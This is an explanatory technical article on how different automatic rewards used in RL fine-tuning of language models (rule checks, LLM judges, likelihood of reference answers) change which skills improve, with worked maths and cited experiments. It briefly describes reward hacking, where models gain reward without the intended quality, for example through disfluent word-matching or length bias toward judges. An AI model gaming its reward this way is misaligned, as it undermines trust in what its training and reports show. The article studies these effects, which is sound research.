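# How the choice of automatic reward affects which skills fine-tuning improves

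## How an automatic reward changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by drawing tokens one after another. Pretraining sets those probabilities from a very large body of text, and fine-tuning adjusts them for a narrower purpose. One way to fine-tune is to give the model good answers to imitate. Another is to score the model's own outputs, so nobody has to write the answers. The model in training, usually called the policy, writes several outputs for the same prompt, a scorer gives each one a number, and a training step raises the probability of the higher-scoring ones. The updated policy then writes new outputs, and the cycle repeats.

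An automatic reward is a score that a program or another model gives to an output, without a person rating that output. Human scoring is slower and more expensive. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of a single human preference judgement at about a dollar or more, and one from a frontier model at less than a cent. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, describes work on translation and summarisation in the 2010s that rewarded models for using the same words as a reference text. The models learned to produce the relevant words, but their sentences were not fluent. This is an early case of reward hacking, in which a model gains reward without gaining the quality the reward was meant to measure.

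Take an invented prompt: "Pens are 3 for £2. What do 12 cost? Explain to a child." Suppose the policy writes three outputs.

- **Bare:** "£8", and nothing else.
- **Warm:** a long, friendly explanation about packs of pens on a shop counter. It sorts the 12 pens into four packs, counts up in twos, stops one pack early and ends on £6.
- **Loop:** "The pens cost the pens cost the pens cost", and so on for forty tokens.

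A good answer would be both correct and friendly, but none of the policy's three outputs is both. Training can only raise or lower the probability of outputs the policy has produced, so its effect depends on how the scorer ranks these three.

### From scores to a changed policy

The simpler route turns the scores into preference pairs. A preference pair is two outputs for one prompt, one marked chosen ($y_c$) and the other rejected ($y_r$). Direct preference optimization (DPO) then adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ to reduce this loss:

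$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\beta$ is a constant that the trainer sets, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The shift $\Delta(y)$ is the change in an output's log-probability under the policy since training began. At the start, both shifts are zero and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising the chosen output's log-probability by 1 and lowering the rejected one's by 2 reduces the loss to 0.55.

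The loss would fall to the same 0.55 if the chosen output's log-probability *dropped* by 1 and the rejected one's dropped by 4, because the loss depends only on the gap between them. Lambert reports that both probabilities do often fall in practice. Some researchers suspect that the freed probability goes to outputs that are in none of the pairs, though the effect is not well understood. Plain DPO also treats narrow and wide wins alike, because each pair records only which output won.

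Reinforcement learning keeps the scores as numbers. Its basic update, the policy gradient, is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The second factor is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make output $y$ more probable. The first factor, the advantage $A$, gives the size and sign of the step. It is positive for an output that did better than expected and negative for one that did worse. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the common choice for training on mathematics, takes "expected" to mean the average of the other attempts at the same prompt. For a group of outputs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$,

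$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation.

If a rule gives Bare a reward of 1 and the other two outputs 0, the advantages are +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. GRPO applies each output's advantage to all of its tokens. Training therefore lowers the probability of Warm's sensible first half, about the four packs of pens, along with the mistake at the end, and raises the probability of Bare even though it contains no explanation.

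When every output in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. After division by the standard deviation, a single correct output among eight gets an advantage of 2.65, while each of four correct outputs among eight gets 1. Some researchers want to drop the division because it gives more weight to prompts where nearly all outputs succeed or nearly all fail. Lambert points out that dropping it would reduce the relative weight of a lone success on a hard problem, which may be the most useful output in the batch.

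Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm, trains an additional model to predict the reward still to come from each point in the text, and so gives each token its own advantage. It also limits the size of each step. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the slightly older policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximises

$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\right)$$

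Once a token with a positive advantage becomes more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as probable as it was when sampled, the clipped objective is constant and the token no longer contributes a gradient. The same happens when a token with a negative advantage falls below $1-\varepsilon$ times its original probability. GRPO normally keeps this clipping but drops PPO's value model.

### The KL penalty

Clipping limits a single step, but many small steps can still carry the policy a long way. Trainers therefore often add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of the starting model. The full objective becomes

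$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows when the policy favours text that the starting model found unlikely. This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

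where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the best policy is the starting model with each output reweighted by its reward. Suppose the starting model gives Bare a probability of 0.2, Warm 0.7 and Loop 0.1, and the rule pays 1 for Bare alone. With $\beta = 0.5$ the solution is about 0.65, 0.31 and 0.04. With $\beta = 0.1$ Bare takes almost everything. An output that the starting model would never write stays at zero whatever its reward, which is one reason to ask whether this kind of training adds ability at all.

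DPO comes from the same equation. Solving it for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Two outputs for one prompt share the same $Z(x)$, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels it and leaves the bracketed term in the DPO loss. Reinforcement learning and DPO therefore aim at the same kind of target, but in practice reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the changing policy, while plain DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs.

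"With a KL penalty" can refer to several procedures. Computing the divergence exactly requires summing over every possible output, so trainers estimate it from samples and then either subtract the estimate from the reward, as in PPO for chat models, or add it to the loss, as in GRPO. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tried two estimators in both positions while training models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics. The plain log-ratio worked well when they subtracted it from the reward. When they added it to the loss, its gradient averaged to zero, so it did not restrain the model, and some of those runs became unstable. With a second, lower-variance estimator, training collapsed when they subtracted it from the reward but was stable when they added it to the loss, even though its gradient is biased there.

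Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty also slows training and may not improve the result, and that several recent projects have dropped it for rule-based rewards. They consider dropping it riskier when the score comes from a reward model or an LLM judge, since those are easier to exploit.

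### Kinds of automatic reward

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sorts rewards into three groups by their source of supervision: reward models trained on preference data, fixed rules, and language models prompted as judges. Ackermann and colleagues use the same division and treat all three as proxies for a true reward that nobody can compute. A slightly different grouping is more useful for studying which skills improve. It combines reward models and LLM judges, because both use a model to evaluate an output, and adds a separate group for likelihood rewards, which don't fit neatly into any of the original three.

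A rule-based reward comes from a fixed program. For mathematics, the program extracts the final answer from a marked box and compares it with the reference answer, a known good answer stored with the prompt. For code, it runs the output against unit tests and gives a reward of 1 if all of them pass, or sometimes a fraction for partial success. Many rules add a second reward for format, such as putting the answer in the box, so part of what looks like a reward for correctness may be a reward for format.

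A likelihood reward is based on the probability that a language model assigns to some text. Papers use the term for at least three different quantities.

*The policy's probability of the reference answer.* The policy writes a chain of thought $z$, meaning the reasoning text before its answer. The trainer then puts the reference answer $a^*$ after that reasoning and computes

$$r = \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)$$

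*GeneralThinker* (2026) does this literally. It cuts the output at the answer box, inserts the true answer and feeds the text back to the policy. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares versions with and without the logarithm, and with and without averaging over tokens. The choice matters even for a short answer. If three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, their geometric mean is 0.20 and their ordinary mean is 0.60. *RLPR* (2025) uses the ordinary mean so that one unexpected synonym doesn't give an otherwise well-supported answer a low score. Warm might earn some reward under any of these versions, since four packs at £2 each point towards £8 even though the counting was wrong.

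A confidence reward is based on the policy's probability of its own output and uses no reference answer. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) takes the mean probability of the final-answer tokens in the model's own solution. A policy confident that the answer is £6 would earn a high reward for writing £6, even if that is wrong. The paper's training method builds its preference pairs from correctness as well as confidence, so it does not test confidence alone. Other versions average over the whole output, which favours predictable text, including repetition.

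*Another model's probability of the output.* Here a second model reads what the policy wrote and reports how likely it finds the text. In on-policy distillation, for instance, a teacher model scores each token that the student writes. The KL penalty contains a score of this kind too. For a single output, the reward minus the penalty is

$$r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

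The middle term rewards the policy for text to which the starting model assigns high probability. The last term penalizes the policy for assigning high probability to its own outputs, which preserves variety. Without this penalty, the policy that maximized the middle term would produce the starting model's single most probable output every time.

### Reward models and LLM judges

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an output into one number. It is trained on pairs of outputs in which a person or another model has chosen the better one. The loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the chosen output and $y_r$ is the rejected one. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. The pairs determine which outputs the model scores highly, so changing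 the standard of quality requires collecting new pairs and training again.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. Whoever runs it can change the criteria by editing its prompt, show it the reference answer, or give it a rubric (a list of points to check, often written for the specific prompt being answered). *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls reward models that produce a scalar from a trained head discriminative, and those that write a verdict in text generative. The distinction isn't strict, since developers also train models specifically to judge, and some systems take the score from the judge's probability for the next word in its verdict. That score is also a language model probability, but it applies to the verdict and doesn't measure how predictable the judged output was. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement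 Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also distinguishes scores for the whole output from scores for each reasoning step.

Neither kind of scorer is always better. Lambert finds that judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on benchmarks built for reward models. Gehrmann asked several language models whether summaries were faithful to their source articles, using 7,793 examples with human ratings. The best judge reached a correlation of 0.50 with the human ratings, compared with 0.59 for an older model trained on that task. He notes that quirks of the annotation may explain part of the gap. The older model's training also gave it an advantage, and a judge is still useful where no such training data exist.

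### Three scorers, three winners

The pens example can now go through each family, using invented numbers. The policy gave Bare's two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. Warm has 60 tokens, with a typical probability of 0.45. Loop has 40 tokens. The first five had a probability of 0.2 each, and the other 35 had 0.98 each because the pattern was established by then. The judge's prompt calls for friendly detail and has no instruction to check the sum.

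| Scorer | Bare (£8) | Warm (£6) | Loop | Best over worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: final amount is £8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Bare over Warm or Loop |
| LLM judge, 1 to 10 | 4 | 8 | 1 | Warm over Loop |
| Policy's average log-probability per token | −0.60 | −0.80 | −0.22 | Loop over Warm |
| Policy's total log-probability | −1.2 | −47.9 | −8.8 | Bare over Warm |

The judge and the average likelihood select the same two outputs but rank them in opposite order, so DPO would push the policy in opposite directions. Summing the log-probabilities rather than averaging them makes Bare win instead of Loop. Bare wins because it has only two tokens and every extra token lowers the total, not because of its arithmetic. The judge's choice is just as fragile, since one more line in its prompt, asking it to work out the price first, might well put Bare ahead of Warm.

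Of these scorers, only the rule reliably rewards the right price, but it would give a correct answer the same score even if the rest of the text were gibberish. The effects of such preferences accumulate over thousands of prompts. Training on the rule alone does not reward a policy for explaining anything to a child, while training on this judge leaves it unrewarded for checking its sums.

### How to tell what improved

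Experiments on these rewards mostly use a handful of tests. MATH500 has 500 competition problems from the larger MATH collection, and a program marks the final answers. AIME (the American Invitational Mathematics Examination) is much harder. There are two exams a year, each with 15 questions that have whole-number answers. One question out of a year's 30 is worth 3.3 percentage points, so researchers usually average over many attempts. HumanEval has 164 problems that each require a short Python function, which is checked with unit tests.

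The usual tests for open-ended writing are AlpacaEval 2, with 805 instructions, and Arena-Hard, with 500 difficult prompts taken from real users. In both, an LLM judge compares the model's answer with a baseline model's. Judges tend to favour longer answers, so AlpacaEval 2 reports a length-controlled win rate, which is how often the judge prefers the model's answer after correcting for length. A model that was trained with one LLM judge and does well with another may have improved, or it may have learned what such judges like, so gains on these two tests are weaker evidence for judge-based rewards than for other rewards.

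Small differences on any of these tests may be noise. Lambert cites figures from Olmo 3, an open model whose developers repeated their evaluations under identical settings. The standard deviation on most of them was between 0.25 and 1.5 points.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means better prediction. With the invented numbers above, the policy's perplexity is about 1.8 on Bare, 2.2 on Warm and 1.2 on Loop, so a low value on the policy's own text does not show that the text is good. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measure perplexity on reference answers, where a low value means that the policy assigns high probability to good answers.

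The last measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem once in twenty tries has a 5% chance of solving it in one attempt (pass@1) and a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64). Suppose fine-tuning raises pass@1 to 60% and leaves pass@64 about the same. A user would see a much better model, but the original could already solve nearly all the same problems with repeated sampling. This suggests sharpening, which means raising the probability of outputs the model was already relatively likely to produce.

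## The case for rewarding the likelihood of a known answer

A short program can check a numerical answer such as "£8", but not a proof or an explanation of why a contract is void. Many datasets store a good answer to such questions, so a likelihood reward can instead score the policy's chain of thought by how probable it makes the stored answer.

Advocates point out that this reward works on any question with a stored answer and needs no checker. The feedback is also graded, so a chain of thought that raises the probability of the right answer from 5% to 20% earns more than one that leaves it at 5%, even though the model would usually answer wrongly after either. Kwiatkowski and colleagues add that the logarithm of this probability is close to what pretraining already maximises, so the same training signal could be used for both arithmetic and essays. The reward also takes little compute,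 because scoring a stored answer requires one pass through the model and generates no text. Computing it took about 5% of training time in *NOVER* (2025), which applies the idea to story-writing, translation and questions about emotions.

Checkers can be poor outside mathematics. *RLPR* had people mark eight outputs as right or wrong for each of 50 general and 50 mathematical prompts, then measured how reliably each reward ranked the right ones higher (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). A rule-based checker scored 0.95 on mathematics but only 0.61 on general questions, where it often rejected correct answers in unexpected wording. A language model trained as a checker scored 0.92 on mathematics and 0.69 on general questions. The average probability of the reference answer's tokens scored higher than the trained checker on both sets, even when a model with half a billion parameters computed it.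 The sample is small, but the gap on general questions is wide.

### A probability in place of a checker

Under a binary reward, the policy writes a chain of thought $z$, samples an answer $a$ and earns 1 if $a$ matches the reference answer $a^*$. For a given chain of thought, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z)}\left[\mathbf{1}\{a = a^*\}\right] = \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)$$

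Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) build on this identity in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. Instead of sampling an answer, their method, VeriFree, uses the probability on the right-hand side as the reward. Suppose that after some chain of thought the policy would give the correct answer, "£8", 30% of the time. A binary reward would be 1 about three times in ten and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. The expected update is the same, and Zhou and colleagues prove that its variance is never higher with VeriFree, because the method removes the randomness of sampling the answer.

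The identity holds only if a single string counts as correct. A policy that reasons perfectly but usually writes "8 pounds" would receive little reward if the reference answer is written differently. To test how much this matters, Zhou and colleagues added equivalent correct answers to a set of mathematics problems and found a slight improvement. Their main experiments used only the roughly 61,000 questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens.

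Training on these questions with the likelihood reward raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model's score from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics. The same model trained with a separate checker model reached 65.9%. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 63.5% with the likelihood reward and 63.0% with the checker, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 46.9% and 47.0%. The likelihood reward therefore did about as well as a checker model, without needing to run one.

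### Averages, logarithms and groups

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. If each token in a 200-token answer has probability 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-60}$. If training raises each token's probability to 0.51, the answer's probability grows about fiftyfold but remains effectively zero.

*RLPR* replaces the product with the mean:

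$$r = \frac{1}{|a^*|} \sum_{t=1}^{|a^*|} \pi_\theta(a^*_t \mid x, z, a^*_{<t})$$

The trainer then subtracts the score that the answer gets without a chain of thought and sets negative results to zero, so that useless reasoning doesn't earn a reward when the answer is easy to guess. The mean has a weakness on long text, because one decisive wrong number in 200 tokens can change it by at most 0.005.

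The log-probability reward adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities instead:

$$r = \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z) = \sum_{t=1}^{|a^*|} \log \pi_\theta(a^*_t \mid x, z, a^*_{<t})$$

Some versions divide this sum by the answer's length, which gives long answers less weight relative to short ones. The choice of formula decides how much the same improvement is worth:

| Reward | One-token answer rises from 0.01 to 0.02 | 200 tokens rise from 0.50 to 0.51 each |
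|---|---|---|
| Probability | +0.01 | about +$3 \times 10^{-59}$ |
| Average token probability | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Log-probability | +0.69 | +3.96 |
| Average log-probability | +0.69 | +0.02 |

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, start from a slightly different goal. They want to raise the logarithm of the policy's overall chance of giving the reference answer, across all the chains of thought it might write. The plain log-probability reward takes the logarithm for each chain first and averages afterwards. By Jensen's inequality, that gives a figure no higher than the target:

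$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)\right] \le \log \mathbb{E}_z\left[\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)\right]$$

Their method, JEPO, narrows the gap by averaging the probabilities over a group of $G$ chains before taking the logarithm:

$$r_{\text{group}} = \log \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_G}{G}, \qquad p_i = \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z_i)$$

Each chain's advantage is this group reward minus the same quantity computed without that chain. If two chains give the reference answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.005, comparing each chain's log-probability with the other's gives advantages of +4.6 and −4.6. JEPO gives +3.9 and −0.7 before any rescaling. It penalises a failed attempt only lightly when another attempt in the group has worked, which leaves the policy freer to try different approaches.

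### One gradient, two kinds of training

An ordinary reward is a fixed number that comes from outside the policy. A likelihood reward depends on the policy's own parameters, so training can increase it in two ways: by writing better chains of thought, or by making the stored answer more probable after whatever chain the policy wrote. Writing the expected reward as $J = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)$ and applying the product rule gives both:

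$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\underbrace{\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)}_{\text{reinforcement}} + \underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)}_{\text{supervised}}\Big]$$

The reinforcement term is the policy gradient from the previous section, with the log-probability of the reference answer as the reward. The supervised term is ordinary fine-tuning on that answer, with the chain of thought as extra context. If the chain of thought is empty, only the supervised term remains.

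VeriFree also has a supervised term, but multiplies it by $\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)$. Zhou and colleagues think this weighting is an advantage. In their example, the policy's reasoning leads to 7 apples when the answer is 6. With a fixed weight of 1, training still pushes the policy to write "6" after that reasoning, which could teach it to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning. VeriFree would give that chain a small weight.

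Tang and colleagues' experiments support this worry only for short answers. On MATH, a weight of 0.01 or less on the supervised term worked best. On long proofs, they needed a weight of about 1, and removing the term made the model worse at predicting unseen proofs. They suggest that a chain of thought for a short problem leads straight to the answer, but one for a proof is more like an outline, so the policy still has to learn to write the proof itself.

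*RLPR* and *GeneralThinker* have no supervised term. They use the likelihood as a fixed score to reinforce the policy's whole output, including the answer it wrote. In the pens example, Warm might get a good score for its four packs, and training would make its "£6" more probable too.

### Why the logarithm favours hard questions

If $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, then

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\, \nabla_\theta p$$

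Rewarding the logarithm of the known answer's probability $p$, rather than $p$ itself, multiplies the gradient by $1/p$, which is 100 when $p$ is 0.01 and about 1.1 when $p$ is 0.9. Raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.69 to the logarithm, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 adds only 0.011.

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, connect this to pass@k. They expand the logarithm as a series and show that

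$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}k$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning on a binary reward keeps only the first term, pass@1. The later terms matter when success is rare, since a question that the policy solves once in fifty tries contributes almost nothing to pass@1 but a good deal to pass@50. The effect was tested on an image classifier trained from scratch, where the exact likelihood is easy to compute. Standard reinforcement learning made little progress from its low starting accuracy, even with 1,024 samples per image. The proposed method, MaxRL, came close to exact likelihood training when it had enough samples.

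MaxRL uses only binary rewards. It divides the update by the number of successful attempts instead of the total number of attempts, which approximates the $1/p$ weighting. A trainer with a good checker can therefore favour hard questions without a likelihood reward. However, MaxRL cannot learn from a question on which every attempt fails, whereas the log-probability of a stored answer still distinguishes better failed attempts from worse ones.

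The extra weight also depends on the training algorithm. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes their overall scale. In a group of two chains that give the known answer probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, the advantages are −1 and +1 whether or not the trainer takes the logarithm. In larger groups the logarithm still changes the spacing between outputs, but the reinforcement term no longer gives hard questions the full factor of $1/p$.

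### Short answers: similar accuracy, less certainty

In February 2026, Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these rewards. They trained two instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, using four datasets. MATH, with about 7,000 training problems, and DeepScaleR, with about 39,000, have short mathematical answers. Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and NuminaProof, a set of mathematical proofs, have long answers and about 50,000 examples each.

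For mathematics the policy wrote 32 outputs per question. The rule-based reward, which this section calls binary, gave 100 for an exact match, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. All the reinforcement learning methods except JEPO compared each output's reward with the average for the other outputs, without dividing by the standard deviation. The results for Llama on MATH, averaged over two runs except for supervised fine-tuning, were:

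| Training | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) | Perplexity on the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.3 |
| Binary reward | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 |
| Probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 |
| Average token probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 3.0 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no chain of thought | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.6 |

The rewards are nearly tied on greedy accuracy, where the model always chooses the most probable next token. On sampled accuracy, where tokens are drawn according to the model's probabilities, the log-probability reward falls almost 7 points behind the binary reward. But its perplexity is far better than the binary reward's and also better than that of supervised fine-tuning, so the chain of thought is useful.

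The same formula explains both differences. A probability reward is almost the same whether the model gives the right answer a 1% chance or none, whereas the log-probability falls without limit as the chance approaches zero. A model trained on log-probability therefore keeps some probability on every plausible answer. Its most probable answer is usually still as good, but a randomly sampled answer is more often one of the alternatives. Perplexity is also almost exactly what the log-probability reward trains for, so better perplexity alone would be weak evidence in its favor. The section on rules and answer checkers covers the overconfidence that binary rewards can cause.

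The pattern held for the other combinations of model and dataset. Greedy accuracy after log-probability training ranged from 0.4 points below to 3.9 points above that of binary training, while sampled accuracy was 7 to 13 points lower. For Qwen on DeepScaleR, binary training raised perplexity from 13.1 to 34.9, while log-probability training lowered it to 1.8. With only two runs per setting, the differences in greedy accuracy are too small to rank the two rewards. Anyone who plans to sample from the model at full temperature has good reason to prefer a binary or plain probability reward.

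These figures also help explain an earlier disagreement. Tang and colleagues found that the plain log-probability reward did worse than JEPO on MATH, but they measured accuracy by sampling. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues reran the comparison with four outputs per question, JEPO reached 35.9% sampled accuracy with Llama, compared with 31.8% for log-probability and 40.3% for the binary reward. They saw no strong difference between JEPO and plain log-probability in greedy accuracy and concluded that JEPO's extra complexity wasn't worthwhile.

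### General questions with short answers

If checkers are weakest outside mathematics, likelihood rewards should help most there. *RLPR* provides some support for this. Its training set contained 77,000 questions, none of them mathematical, and its tests covered four general and three mathematical benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 40.9 to 53.6 with a likelihood reward based on average token probability, and to 52.6 with a rule-based reward. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 35.6 to 42.3 with the likelihood reward and to 38.5 with the rule-based one. Gemma 2 2B rose from 19.9 to 26.0 and 25.3, respectively. The likelihood reward's lead was clear on Llama and small on the other two models.

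The formula used to compute likelihood mattered more than whether the reward was based on likelihood or a rule. When the researchers replaced the average with the probability of the whole answer, Qwen's score on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science problems, fell from 55.4 to 33.5, below the 41.4 it had before any training. VeriFree itself scored 47.6 when they reran it. It differs most obviously in excluding longer answers, for which a whole-answer probability is least informative.

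Adding the likelihood reward to a reliable rule-based reward had mixed results. On mathematical training data, the combination raised the TheoremQA score from 44.8 to 48.8 but lowered the score on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, from 50.0 to 49.0.

*GeneralThinker*, a follow-up from May 2026, offers a cleaner comparison because its models used the same data and settings. On seven mathematics and science benchmarks, the binary reward averaged 31.48% and the log-probability reward 31.49%. The log-probability reward scored higher on all four general benchmarks, averaging 36.4% against 34.6%. These results fit the view that a likelihood reward adds little when a checker works well and more when it doesn't. However, the general benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they don't show how the rewards affect long answers.

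*GeneralThinker* introduces a way to assign credit within a chain of thought. The trainer includes the reference answer in the policy's prompt, measures the probability of each reasoning token, and compares it with the token's probability under the starting model, which has not seen the answer. Tokens that fit the known answer unusually well get a larger advantage, and the others get a smaller one.

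Without limits, this adjustment made training unstable and cut the average on general questions from 36.4% to 34.3%. After the researchers capped it and stopped it from reversing the sign of an advantage, the averages rose to 34.0% on mathematics and science and 37.0% on general questions. More than half of the gain in mathematics and science comes from one small test, AMC23, where the score rose from 20% to 30%. The researchers also warn that the adjustment may favour tokens that give away the answer, whether or not they helped to reach it.

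### Long answers: the vanishing chain of thought

A reward that needs no checker would be most useful for long answers, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues found the most serious problem there. On NuminaProof, log-probability training shortened Llama's chain of thought from 474 tokens to about 9. Almost no reasoning was left, since supervised fine-tuning, which has no chain of thought, is counted as 5 tokens because of formatting. Perplexity on the reference proofs fell from 3.62 to 3.04, the same as with supervised fine-tuning. Qwen's chain shrank from 226 tokens to 5, and its perplexity of 2.77 also matched supervised fine-tuning. On Alpaca, the chains shrank to between 14 and 17 tokens, again with no meaningful advantage over supervised fine-tuning.

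In effect, reinforcement learning had become a form of supervised fine-tuning that used more compute. With the plain probability reward, Llama's chain of thought on the proofs stayed at 470 tokens, but only because the model learned almost nothing, as its perplexity remained at 3.62.

To look for a cause in the starting model, the researchers sampled 1,000 chains of thought for each of 100 questions and compared each chain's length with the log-probability of the reference answer after it. Within a question, longer chains tended to go with a lower log-probability. Since training compares outputs for the same prompt, it would favour shorter chains. The same negative relation appeared on MATH, where chains shortened at first but later recovered. With plain probability on MATH, the relation was slightly positive and chains did not shorten. The negative relation explains how the decline in length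 begins, but not why length recovers for mathematics and not for proofs.

Three remedies failed to produce a better result:

- **A stronger KL penalty** kept the chains long, but the reference answers became less probable.
- **A penalty for short chains**, with thresholds between 100 and 500 tokens, had the same effect.
- **A warm start** addressed the possibility that the model simply wasn't used to writing a proof after a chain of thought. The researchers first fine-tuned it to produce reference answers after its own chains, without training the chains themselves. In the reinforcement learning that followed, chains settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity only came close to that of supervised fine-tuning with equal computing power.

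Two explanations remain untested. Reinforcement learning may need much longer to identify which tokens in a long chain of thought helped. Alternatively, a long answer, unlike a two-token one, may give the model room to reason internally as it writes, so a separate chain of thought would add little.

The best reply to this objection is that the training was too short. Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on proofs from the same source. After the same number of passes through the data, the models trained with JEPO predicted unseen proofs better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues acknowledge this result and accept that they might reproduce it with more computing power. They note that the earlier team trained about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. However, each pass takes more computation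 with JEPO, because the model writes four chains of thought for every proof. These results suggest that a chain of thought can help with proofs, but the benefit may not justify the extra computation.

Both teams judged the models by how well the models predicted one stored proof, and neither graded the proofs the models wrote. A chain of thought that led to a different, equally valid proof would count as a failure on this measure.

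### Judging the long answers themselves

*NOVER* comes closer to measuring the quality of the output. It trained Qwen2.5 base models separately on seven tasks and used an LLM judge to grade the open-ended ones. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.3%, against 38.9% after supervised fine-tuning on the same examples. It scored 50.8% against 37.9% on story-writing, and 26.8% against 23.3% on translation. The supervised models learned to answer without reasoning first, so part of the gain may come simply from using a chain of thought. Qwen's own instruction-tuned model averaged 46.4%, which makes the result less striking, though that model was trained on far more data.

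*NOVER* bases its reward on the perplexity of the reference answer given the policy's reasoning. The trainer ranks the outputs for each prompt by this perplexity and rewards them by rank, with no supervised term. In early versions, the reasoning either grew into long, garbled text or shrank to about a keyword. The formula may have contributed to the growth, because it divides the answer's average negative log-probability by a factor that rises with the length of the reasoning. The longer of two equally helpful chains of reasoning therefore gets the better score.

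Training became stable after three changes. A slowly updated copy of the policy computed the perplexity, an extra reward went to outputs that beat others on both perplexity and brevity, and outputs in the wrong format received no reward. The researchers report more than 200,000 steps without either failure. This is evidence that chains of thought can survive training on free-form answers. But the models, rewards and tests all differ from those of Kwiatkowski and colleagues, so it doesn't show which change would have preserved the chains of thought in their experiments.

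A variation on the story task did not need a stored story. The policy wrote a story and then an assessment of it, and the reward came from the likelihood of an assessment based on a written rubric. The score rose from 50.8% to 64.4%, and human readers preferred the new stories on every point of the rubric.

Supervised fine-tuning clearly outperformed *NOVER* training on one task, FANToM, which asks what each person in a conversation believes. Some of its questions have no answer because the person wasn't present for the relevant part. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 29.7% after supervised fine-tuning and 23.4% after *NOVER* training. The stored answers include refusals, which the model can learn directly through supervised training. The starting model almost never produced a refusal, so reinforcement learning had hardly any to reward.

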